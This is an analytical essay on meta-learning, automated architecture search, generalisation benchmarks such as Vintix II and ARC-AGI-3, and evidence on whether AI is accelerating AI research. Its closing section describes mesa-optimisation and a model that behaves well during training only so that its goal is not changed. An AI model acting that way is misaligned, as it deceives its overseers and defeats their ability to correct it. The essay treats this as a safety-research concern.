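| Test | 150M: baseline | 150M: Context-First | 1.3B: baseline | 1.3B: Context-First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
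| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Synthetic retrieval | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents | – | – | 32.52 | 33.41 |

The new layer was better on all five measures at the larger size, but its lead in synthetic retrieval fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. The perplexity gains also shrank, from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent on WikiText and from 4.4 to 1.6 per cent on LAMBADA. Common-sense accuracy went from slightly below the baseline's to 1.9 points above it. Over 40 per cent of that gain came from one set of yes-or-no questions, on which the baseline did unusually badly.

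Results also varied widely between retrieval tasks, which the averages don't show. In texts of 4,000 tokens at the larger size, Context-First DeltaNet found 50 per cent of long random identifiers, compared with 19 per cent for the baseline. But it found only 74 per cent of numbers hidden in ordinary prose, compared with the baseline's 89 per cent. On real documents, the older Gated DeltaNet scored only 0.2 points below the new design.

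The retrieval test that guided the search was misleading. It gave the model the first piece of each answer and corrected the model after every later piece, which takes less compute than having it write the answer alone. On the simplest task with 4,000 tokens, the small Context-First model scored 98 per cent on this test but 1 per cent when it had to write the answer. The baseline scored 25 and 19 per cent. Across all retrieval tasks, a 21-point lead during the search shrank to the 4-point lead in the table. The failure didn't persist at 1.3 billion parameters, where both models were almost perfect on the simplest task.

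### Did the team's organisation matter?

Liu, An and colleagues repeated the search without some of the team's features. The last column shows how often a new design had higher utility than the earlier candidate it built on.

| Team | Best utility | Designs better than their parent |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No scientific backgrounds | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory between iterations | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
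| Fixed turns instead of the selection rule | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The full team found the best design late in the search, at iteration 68. When the agents had no backgrounds, the search stopped improving after iteration 22. Liu, An and colleagues conclude that diverse backgrounds help a team escape dead ends and that memory and selection help it keep improving.

These conclusions rest on one run per condition and on the best design in each. In the last column, by contrast, agents improved on a parent more often when they took fixed turns or had no backgrounds. Only removing private memory seems to hurt on both measures. It would take several repeated searches to know whether the difference between 1.04 and 0.76 comes from the selection rule or from luck.

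Another search optimised only for language modelling. Its best design had a lower LAMBADA perplexity than Context-First DeltaNet (46.4 compared with 52.3), but did worse on WikiText, common-sense questions and retrieval. Liu, An and colleagues suggest that an average over many predicted words gives little weight to the few words that decide whether an answer is right. Autoresearch optimises only that kind of average, so it may have the same problem.

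### How new are the discoveries?

In all these searches, people chose the problem, the baseline, the tests and most of the surrounding network, and the starting points were strong human designs. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas behind ASI-Arch's proposals, it attributed 52 per cent to the human literature, 38 per cent to earlier experiments and 10 per cent to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original thought was only 7 per cent. These labels are rough, but they are consistent with the most successful designs, which mainly rearranged gates and convolutions.

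The results are still nontrivial. Human researchers also improve on one another's layers in small steps, and Gated DeltaNet-2 is one such step. Context-First DeltaNet is a coherent new update rule, and the agents didn't pick its vector memory or the order of its corrections from a preset list. They did the work of an architecture researcher on a problem that someone else had defined.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because a search that keeps the highest score also favors designs that scored well by chance. If 63 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would be about 2.3 standard deviations too high on average. Retraining the winner at a larger size helps guard against this, and Context-First DeltaNet passed that test. But each model had only one training run, and 1.3 billion parameters is still small for a language model.

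No released model is publicly known to use a layer from ASI-Arch, AIRA or the Context-First search. Hybrids such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use delta-rule layers designed by people. Context-First DeltaNet is too recent to expect adoption yet. The ASI-Arch designs have been public since 2025, but they train more slowly and use more memory, which gives developers a reason to leave them out.

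## How well learned learners handle unfamiliar tasks

The outer loop may learn a memory, a starting point, an update rule or an architecture, but in each case it fits the result to a set of training tasks. How useful the result is depends on how well it performs on other tasks. Published tests of this vary widely in difficulty, and many of the high scores come from the easiest kind.

### Three levels of test

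The easiest test uses *new instances of a familiar kind*. The toy point agent gets a new goal position, or a robot that has learned to push a block has to push it from a new place, as in Meta-World's ML1. *Held-out task families* are harder. In ML10 and ML45, for example, a robot that has practised opening drawers and pressing buttons may have to lock a door. A *new domain* also changes the observations, the actions or the agent's body, as when an agent trained on a robot arm has to play a video game.

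The usual objective averages performance over the training distribution, and Beck and colleagues point out that generalisation gets harder still when the test tasks lie outside it. Bayes' rule shows why. After seeing data D, an ideal learner's belief in task T is

$$p(T \mid D) \propto p(D \mid T)\; p(T)$$

If the training distribution gave a task zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise an exact Bayesian learner's belief in that task above zero. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, because they treat similar inputs similarly, but meta-training doesn't directly optimize their performance on such tasks.

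How unfamiliar a test is depends on the agent's training as well as on the test. A maze is a new domain for an agent that has only moved a robot arm, but if the agent has trained on a million mazes, the maze is another instance of a familiar task.

### Passing the test by memorising

Suppose the point agent trains on N fixed goals. It could learn to calculate the goal's position from the rewards, or it could store the N positions and use the rewards only to pick one. Both strategies work on every training task.

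On a new goal, the memorising agent succeeds only if one of its stored goals happens to lie close enough. If goals are scattered at random over the unit square and success means getting within a distance d, the probability of this, ignoring the edges of the square, is

$$P = 1 - e^{-N\pi d^2}$$

| Training goals | Success within 0.01 | Success within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 27% | almost 100% |
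| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% |

The memorising agent nearly always fails on new instances when it has trained on only 50 goals and the success criterion is strict. If it has trained on 10,000 goals, or the criterion is loose, the same test hardly distinguishes it from an agent that can calculate. A better test places the goals in a part of the square that training never covered, where calculation still works but the memorised goals are useless.

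An agent can also do well without using the data from its trial. If the first camera image shows a door with a lock, a network can recognise the task and use a stored policy. The outer loop then does little to develop the memory or the inner loop, so the agent will lack them when a task requires them.

### Telling adaptation from a good first guess

The simplest way to check whether an agent learns during a trial is to compare its first episode with later ones. Suppose agent A scores 80 in its first episode and 82 in its tenth, while agent B goes from 20 to 70. Agent B learned far more during the trial. Agent A is still the better choice for the job, but almost all of its performance came from training.

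The check has two weaknesses. An agent may adapt within its first episode, as VariBAD does, so it also helps to rerun the test with the agent's memory switched off. Some papers also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the success rate rises with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with a fixed 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt solves about 66 per cent of tasks within three independent attempts. LaMer's evaluation avoided this problem by giving agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning the same three attempts.

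### Vintix II

In *Vintix II*, one of the broadest recent tests, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer on 209 tasks from 10 domains, including robot arms and hands, simulated driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. This type of model learns to predict the best action from a context of past interactions. Theirs has 928 million parameters, and its training data covers about 710 million steps.

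The original method mostly chose from a short list of actions, but a robot's actions are continuous, and several quite different ones may be good. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a model that predicts one bell curve may steer into the middle. Vintix II instead uses *flow matching*, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. In training, it mixes noise x₀ with the best action a* and learns the direction from one to the other:

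$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^*, \qquad v(x_t, t, h) \approx a^* - x_0$$

Here t runs from 0 to 1 and h is the transformer's summary of the context. If the noise is 0.2 and the best action is 1.0, the halfway point is 0.6 and the network should output 0.8. Different random starts can then lead to different good actions.

Polubarov and colleagues tested the model on 46 held-out tasks and on simulated robots with altered gravity or viscosity. In one condition the context contained 2,500 steps from an expert, and in the other it started empty and filled with the model's own experience. The table gives the range of scores across tasks in six of the domains, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

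| Domain | What is new at test | Empty context | Expert demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Higher values of one setting | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Heating and cooling | Mixed weather instead of hot or cool | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| 2D physics puzzles | Six other puzzles | 0.0 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World robot arm | Five held-out task families | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
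| Humanoid body | Three other poses or movements | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Pair of robot hands | Four other tasks | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |

Most of the good results come from tests that differ least from training. By my count of the published task lists, 24 of the 46 held-out tasks are familiar ones with a different setting, month, climate or road layout.

 The model came close to the expert on most of these even from an empty context.

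The five Meta-World families show the effect of demonstrations most clearly. Compared with an empty context, demonstrations raised the model's score from 0.6 to 1.0 at locking a door, from 0.2 to 0.9 at unlocking one, and from 0.1 to 1.0 at inserting an object by hand. At picking an object from a bin and closing a box, the model scored zero from an empty context and still scored zero with 25 expert episodes in its context.

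Demonstrations make the test easier because they show the model what the goal is, which object matters and which movements earn reward, so it only has to copy those movements and adjust for small differences. From an empty context, it has to discover all this by acting. Its training prepares it poorly for this because it learns to predict the best action, never to choose an action to gain information. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model's exploration at test time is still limited. They also cite several studies arguing that adapting to ML45's held-out families is unrealistic without extra information.

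The empty context reportedly did about as well as demonstrations in 8 of the 10 domains, but these include the humanoid body, where neither worked. On training tasks in four domains, the model performed almost as well as the expert from the first episode, which suggests that it mostly recognised those tasks. However, its action choices narrowed as the context grew, so it was using the evidence.

The experiment doesn't measure how well the model handles new domains. Each group of tasks with the same inputs and outputs has its own input and output layers, so the model can't run on a task with a format that matches none of these groups. One held-out task for the robot hands had an unmatched format, and Polubarov and colleagues counted it as a zero.

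### The challenge from fine-tuning

Vintix II performs much better on new task instances than on new task families, a gap that critics of meta-RL had pointed to years earlier. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) argued that most meta-RL successes involved variations of one task, such as running forwards or backwards. It compared three meta-RL methods with a simpler approach, multi-task training followed by fine-tuning.

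| Test | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | Layout and colours | Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, a robot arm | Objects and goals | Fine-tuning matched Reptile and clearly beat PEARL and training from scratch |
| Atari | Almost everything | No method had a consistent advantage over training from scratch |

PEARL's failure fits the second kind of shortcut described above. On RLBench, it started at the same level as the multi-task agent and stayed there, although it kept updating its belief about the task. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different that one image was enough to tell them apart, so the encoder never had to learn to extract useful information from experience.

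*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) found that both multi-task training with fine-tuning and a gradient-based meta-learner improved much faster than PEARL on the test tasks of Meta-World's ML45 benchmark. When a task lies outside the training distribution, gradient steps can keep changing the policy, so adaptation isn't limited to what a network with fixed weights can do.

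The 2022 study is open to some good objections. Fine-tuning used 2 million steps on each Coinrun level, far more than the handful of episodes in which meta-RL aims to adapt. The tasks were also chosen so that a single observation identifies them, which removes the hidden information that agents like PEARL and RL² are trained to discover. The robot and Atari agents had at most 10 training tasks, a limitation that Mandi and colleagues acknowledge, and RL² was tested only on Coinrun.

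Later agents have done better on unfamiliar tasks. The Adaptive Agent improved from episode to episode on most held-out tasks, and LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning on household chores absent from training. METTA outperformed other meta-RL methods on Meta-World's held-out families, but its tests didn't include a fine-tuned multi-task agent. The 2022 challenge therefore still holds for tasks that are easy to recognise and allow plenty of practice, but it is much weaker for tasks with hidden rules and only a few attempts.

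### When the benchmark changes

The undocumented change to Meta-World's reward functions makes some comparisons between papers unreliable. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed the difference between its baseline results and the original ones to this change. McLean and colleagues later measured the size of the effect.

McLean and colleagues' clearest example comes from multi-task learning. In a published comparison on 10 tasks, a method called MOORE had a success rate of 88.7 per cent and an older one, Soft Modularization, had 71.8 per cent. The figure for Soft Modularization matches what McLean and colleagues obtained with the old rewards. When they ran both methods with the new rewards, MOORE reached 83.2 per cent and Soft Modularization 84.9 per cent, so MOORE's apparent lead of 17 points disappeared.

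In meta-RL, RL² did much better with Meta-World's new rewards than with the old ones, probably because it receives the reward as an input and the old rewards were far larger. MAML did about equally well with both. With the new rewards, there was no statistically significant difference between MAML and RL² on the held-out task families of ML10 and ML45, and neither did very well. Rankings of the two methods in older Meta-World papers may therefore reflect the reward scale more than the ability to adapt.

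### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can learn a game without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, each played on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells with a few keys or mouse clicks. The agent has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so the agent has to remember what it has learned.

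Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 private games deliberately use different mechanics, and random play must solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries. Ten people tested each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So the claim that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person would finish every one.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

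$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels have more weight. An agent that finished only the easy first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7 per cent. In March 2026, the four frontier models in the first official test scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

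| 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Best listed score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

For the November models, the last column follows ARC Prize's *Results*, and the scores on the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 posts "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" and "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

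The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The adapted setup for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup at maximum reasoning effort and 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to "none".

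This led to a dispute about fair comparison. OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that a generic setup understates what its models can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable but setups built for the benchmark are not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard one. Even so, the best score on the standard setup rose from 0.5 to 79 per cent in eight months.

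These results are strong evidence of fast adaptation. The rules are hidden and differ from game to game, so a good first guess isn't enough, and luck almost never solves a level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of its plans, using a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. The model learned in its context, as RL² and the Adaptive Agent do.

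The scores don't show how the models acquired this ability, which could have come from a meta-RL objective or from ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained its July improvement and suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as possible causes.

Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles. When Gemini 3 solved these puzzles, its reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt never mentioned colours. A model can generate and solve millions of puzzles and train on the solutions, covering the space of possible tasks densely, like the point agent with 10,000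 stored goals. ARC-AGI-3 would then test the model on held-out families, not on a new domain. The model would still have to work out each private game's rules, but its training would already have covered rules of a similar kind.

### What predicts transfer

The number of training tasks matters, but mainly through their variety. The Adaptive Agent did better with a larger pool of tasks, and in Coinrun, more training levels improved the multi-task agent before and after fine-tuning. By contrast, McLean and colleagues found that MAML did about equally well on Meta-World's test tasks after training on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task. Forty-five is still a small number, since tasks that differ in ten independent ways, with ten possibilities for each, have 10 billion combinations. DiscoRL's update rules also transferred better when they came from richer environments.

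Overlap between training and test tasks is the most consistent predictor of how well learned learners handle unfamiliar tasks. Mandi and colleagues saw clear benefits from earlier training in Coinrun, where the character and objects stay the same, and on RLBench, where the robot arm stays the same. They saw little benefit between Atari games, which have almost nothing in common. Vintix II shows the same pattern across its domains. Even the move from static to interactive puzzles can be too large a change. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles and 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's interactive ones.

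A longer context helps when the agent can use what it contains. Vintix II improved with longer demonstrations in three domains, including Meta-World, and stayed about the same in the others. Its context is limited to 4,096 steps, or only about 40 Meta-World episodes. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when its setup changed, including what it could carry from one action to the next, while its weights stayed the same. But Vintix II scored zero on bin-picking even after 25 demonstrations, which shows that memory can't replace a missing skill.

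## What this implies for the pace of AI progress

Better learners could speed up AI research. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune argued that learned solutions in machine learning eventually replace hand-designed ones. Vision researchers, for example, used to write edge and texture detectors by hand, until networks that learned features from images did better. Clune expected the same change for architectures and learning algorithms. He proposed *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn both and also create the training environments. Architecture search, DiscoRL and the Adaptive Agent's automatic curriculum each address one part of this plan.

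Progress could also accelerate through a feedback loop in which each better learner helps design the next. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, suggests that self-improvement may be the only capability people need to develop, because an AI that could improve its own learning algorithm could discover the rest. But Kirsch also points out that most meta-learners do well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. Learned algorithms can't fully replace human-designed ones until they also work on a wide range of problems.

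Learning algorithms also take much more computation to learn than features do. One batch of images is enough to improve a feature slightly, but judging a learning algorithm requires training agents with it, which is why DiscoRL's discovery run needed so much computing power.

A feedback loop does not guarantee that progress accelerates. Suppose every improvement doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long to arrive, and progress slows even though research is getting faster.

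### Where the gains since 2017 came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break down progress in training language models. They measured a new algorithm by its *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 10 means the new algorithm needs a tenth of the computation to match the old one. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over about the same period, training computation grew roughly 10 million-fold, so scale contributed more than algorithms.

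Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers, removed later improvements from the transformers, and extrapolated the results to 2023 training budgets. They could account for a gain of about 3,360 times. The shares in the table are calculated from the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
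| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 | 12% |

Human researchers made both of the large advances. Some designed the transformer, and others found the better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, by training many models of different sizes.

Automated search has contributed some smaller improvements. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used it in 2017 to find Swish, an activation function that many language models now use in a modified form. People had already proposed nearly the same function, however, and Gundlach and colleagues measured only small gains from activation functions. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs, had cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. These gains are useful but far smaller than the gain from the transformer.

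The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach an easy target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and an estimated 77 times as much at 2017 computing budgets. Automated searches such as ASI-Arch and the one that found Context-First DeltaNet test their candidates on small models, so they could discard a design whose advantage only appears at a much larger size.

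The figures are uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers a very large range, and a better-tuned LSTM would narrow the gap. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times as large as that of Gundlach and colleagues, who suggest that better training data could explain part of the difference. The two large advances still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the assumed difference in scaling by 25 per cent.

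Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took the standard open recipe and the standard open text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. At their largest budget, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Their comparison begins after the transformer replaced the LSTM, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' result.

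Data may matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. Patel and Han also argue that their test undervalues work on models, much of which made very large training runs possible. The scores also come from mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a few changes that help at large scale. It warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

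Since 2024, reinforcement learning has become another large source of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning was responsible for much of the difference. Human researchers devised this kind of training too.

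The record therefore supports only part of Clune's argument. Learned features replaced designed ones, but people have so far made the largest known advances in architectures and training methods. This could change quickly, because AI can now do much of the work that people did by hand. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could test many improvements in data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

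### Less experience, cheaper models and faster research

The methods covered so far could affect the pace of progress in three ways. First, most of these methods reduce the experience an agent needs for each new task. This matters most where experience is slow or expensive to collect, as it is for robots and many office jobs.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. A model that learns a job from a few attempts would avoid much of this problem, but the tests on unfamiliar tasks suggest that it would first need broad training on similar work.

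Other methods reduce the computation needed to train or use models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the training computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

Fast weights contribute to such savings by reducing the compute needed to process long texts. Models that need less compute let a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers on the same chips, which can speed up research.

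Faster research could have the largest effect, because it would speed up progress on everything else, including learning from less experience. But a laboratory's progress depends on every step of its research, and AI speeds up some steps more than others.

### How much faster research can get

Suppose choosing and writing experiments takes a share p of the time, and AI makes this part s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

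$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. A project that took 100 days now takes 64, of which 60 go to running the experiments. Even if choosing and writing took no time, the project would take 60 days, a speed-up of about 1.67.

A researcher with better judgement can reduce the other 60 days too, by reaching the same result with fewer or shorter experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, but the same coding agent writes and runs the code for every model, so differences in programming skill have little effect on the score. Each attempt has up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a widely used AI chip.

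Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost, on average, about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

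The next table shows what this multiplier would mean for the 100-day project if it applied to all the experiments.

| Choosing and writing experiments | Running experiments | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 64 | 1.56 |
| Unchanged | 2.3 times less | 66 | 1.51 |
| 10 times faster | 2.3 times less | 30 | 3.3 |

The two improvements help much more together than either does alone, because together they leave no large part of the project untouched. Real projects are more complicated, since researchers can write one experiment while another runs, and a training run that takes months may not get any shorter.

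The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Newer models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

TasteVal tests only part of a researcher's judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem to work on and chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, which suits AI. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues tested how well models choose problems and methods. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test counts a good idea as a failure if nobody published it that year, so it may underrate the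 models.

Even people disagree when they judge proposals. Anthropic built a similar test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77 per cent of the time.

### Whether computing power limits an acceleration

A *software-only intelligence explosion* is a scenario in which AI keeps improving AI software, and progress accelerates even though the number of chips stays the same. Much of the debate in 2025 and 2026 has been about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this. Economists describe the problem with a formula for research output Y, which depends on computing power C and research labour L:

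$$Y = \big(\tfrac{1}{2} C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter ρ determines how well labour can replace computing power. If both start at 1 and labour then increases tenfold, output rises to 4.3 when ρ = 0.5 and would keep growing with more labour. When ρ = −1, output rises only to 1.8 and cannot exceed 2, however many AI researchers join.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. It could do so fairly well in the basic version of the analysis, but not in a second version, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The data didn't settle which version is right.

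Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow progress in algorithms. If the most valuable algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, researchers without more chips can neither benefit from them nor easily discover them.

The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

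This can't fit the example above if AI only speeds up choosing and writing experiments, because the speed-up in that example can't exceed a factor of 1.67. Either that work takes up at least half of research time, AI also reduces the time spent running experiments, or something other than research speed has contributed.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year, partly because METR saw no clear bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that point.

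Another possible explanation, raised by the commentator nostalgebraist in response to METR's findings, is that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI assistance. Anthropic's models had a similar change of pace in late 2025. METR thinks that other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, but believes AI assistance has since become the main cause.

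The middle position in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) fits the evidence best. A doubling of pace without faster growth in computing power counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps. It doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, which Davidson still considers very plausible. Even reaching that limit would be a very large change. Davidson thinks the question of an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

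### Current measurements of the overall pace

OpenAI published a new kind of evidence in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best basic measure of progress is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The measure is called *log-perplexity*, or *pretraining loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each piece of text, take the probability p that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms:

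$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

If a model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.5 every time, its loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, so a lower loss is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the right continuation used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

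AI assistance is only one possible cause. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could have benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power. The test also uses only code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower the loss without an equal improvement elsewhere.

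Pretraining loss doesn't include what a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. This omission is serious, since GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, on which GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. According to nostalgebraist, the best scores on this index have been rising about twice as fast since 2024 as before.

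Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of problem. If so, part of the acceleration on other tests comes from what developers chose to train for.

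These figures measure only the overall pace of progress. A falling loss could come from better data, a new architecture, a larger training run or an algorithm that an AI wrote. The leading companies don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to separate these causes, so the figures can't show how much meta-learning, fast weights or architecture search has contributed.

### Testing a model that keeps learning

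If models increasingly learn while in use, a safety test of the finished model becomes less reliable. A model that updates some of its weights as it processes input, like the test-time training models, no longer has the weights the testers examined. Even a model with fixed weights can change its behaviour through in-context learning. In the two-task MAML example, a single step removed most of the loss, so a test of the starting weights would have badly underestimated what the model could do after that step.

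The goal that guides this learning may also differ from the one that training rewarded. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). When an outer loop produces a network that searches for good actions, that inner search has its own objective. Training selects for good results on the training tasks, and several objectives may produce the same results.

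Suppose that every goal in the toy task lies on a red patch during meta-training. An agent that learns to find red patches earns as much reward as one that learns to find the goal. If the goal later lies elsewhere, the agent that learned to find red patches still explores and adapts skilfully, but it looks for the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues also described a more dangerous possibility, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves well only so that training doesn't change its goal.

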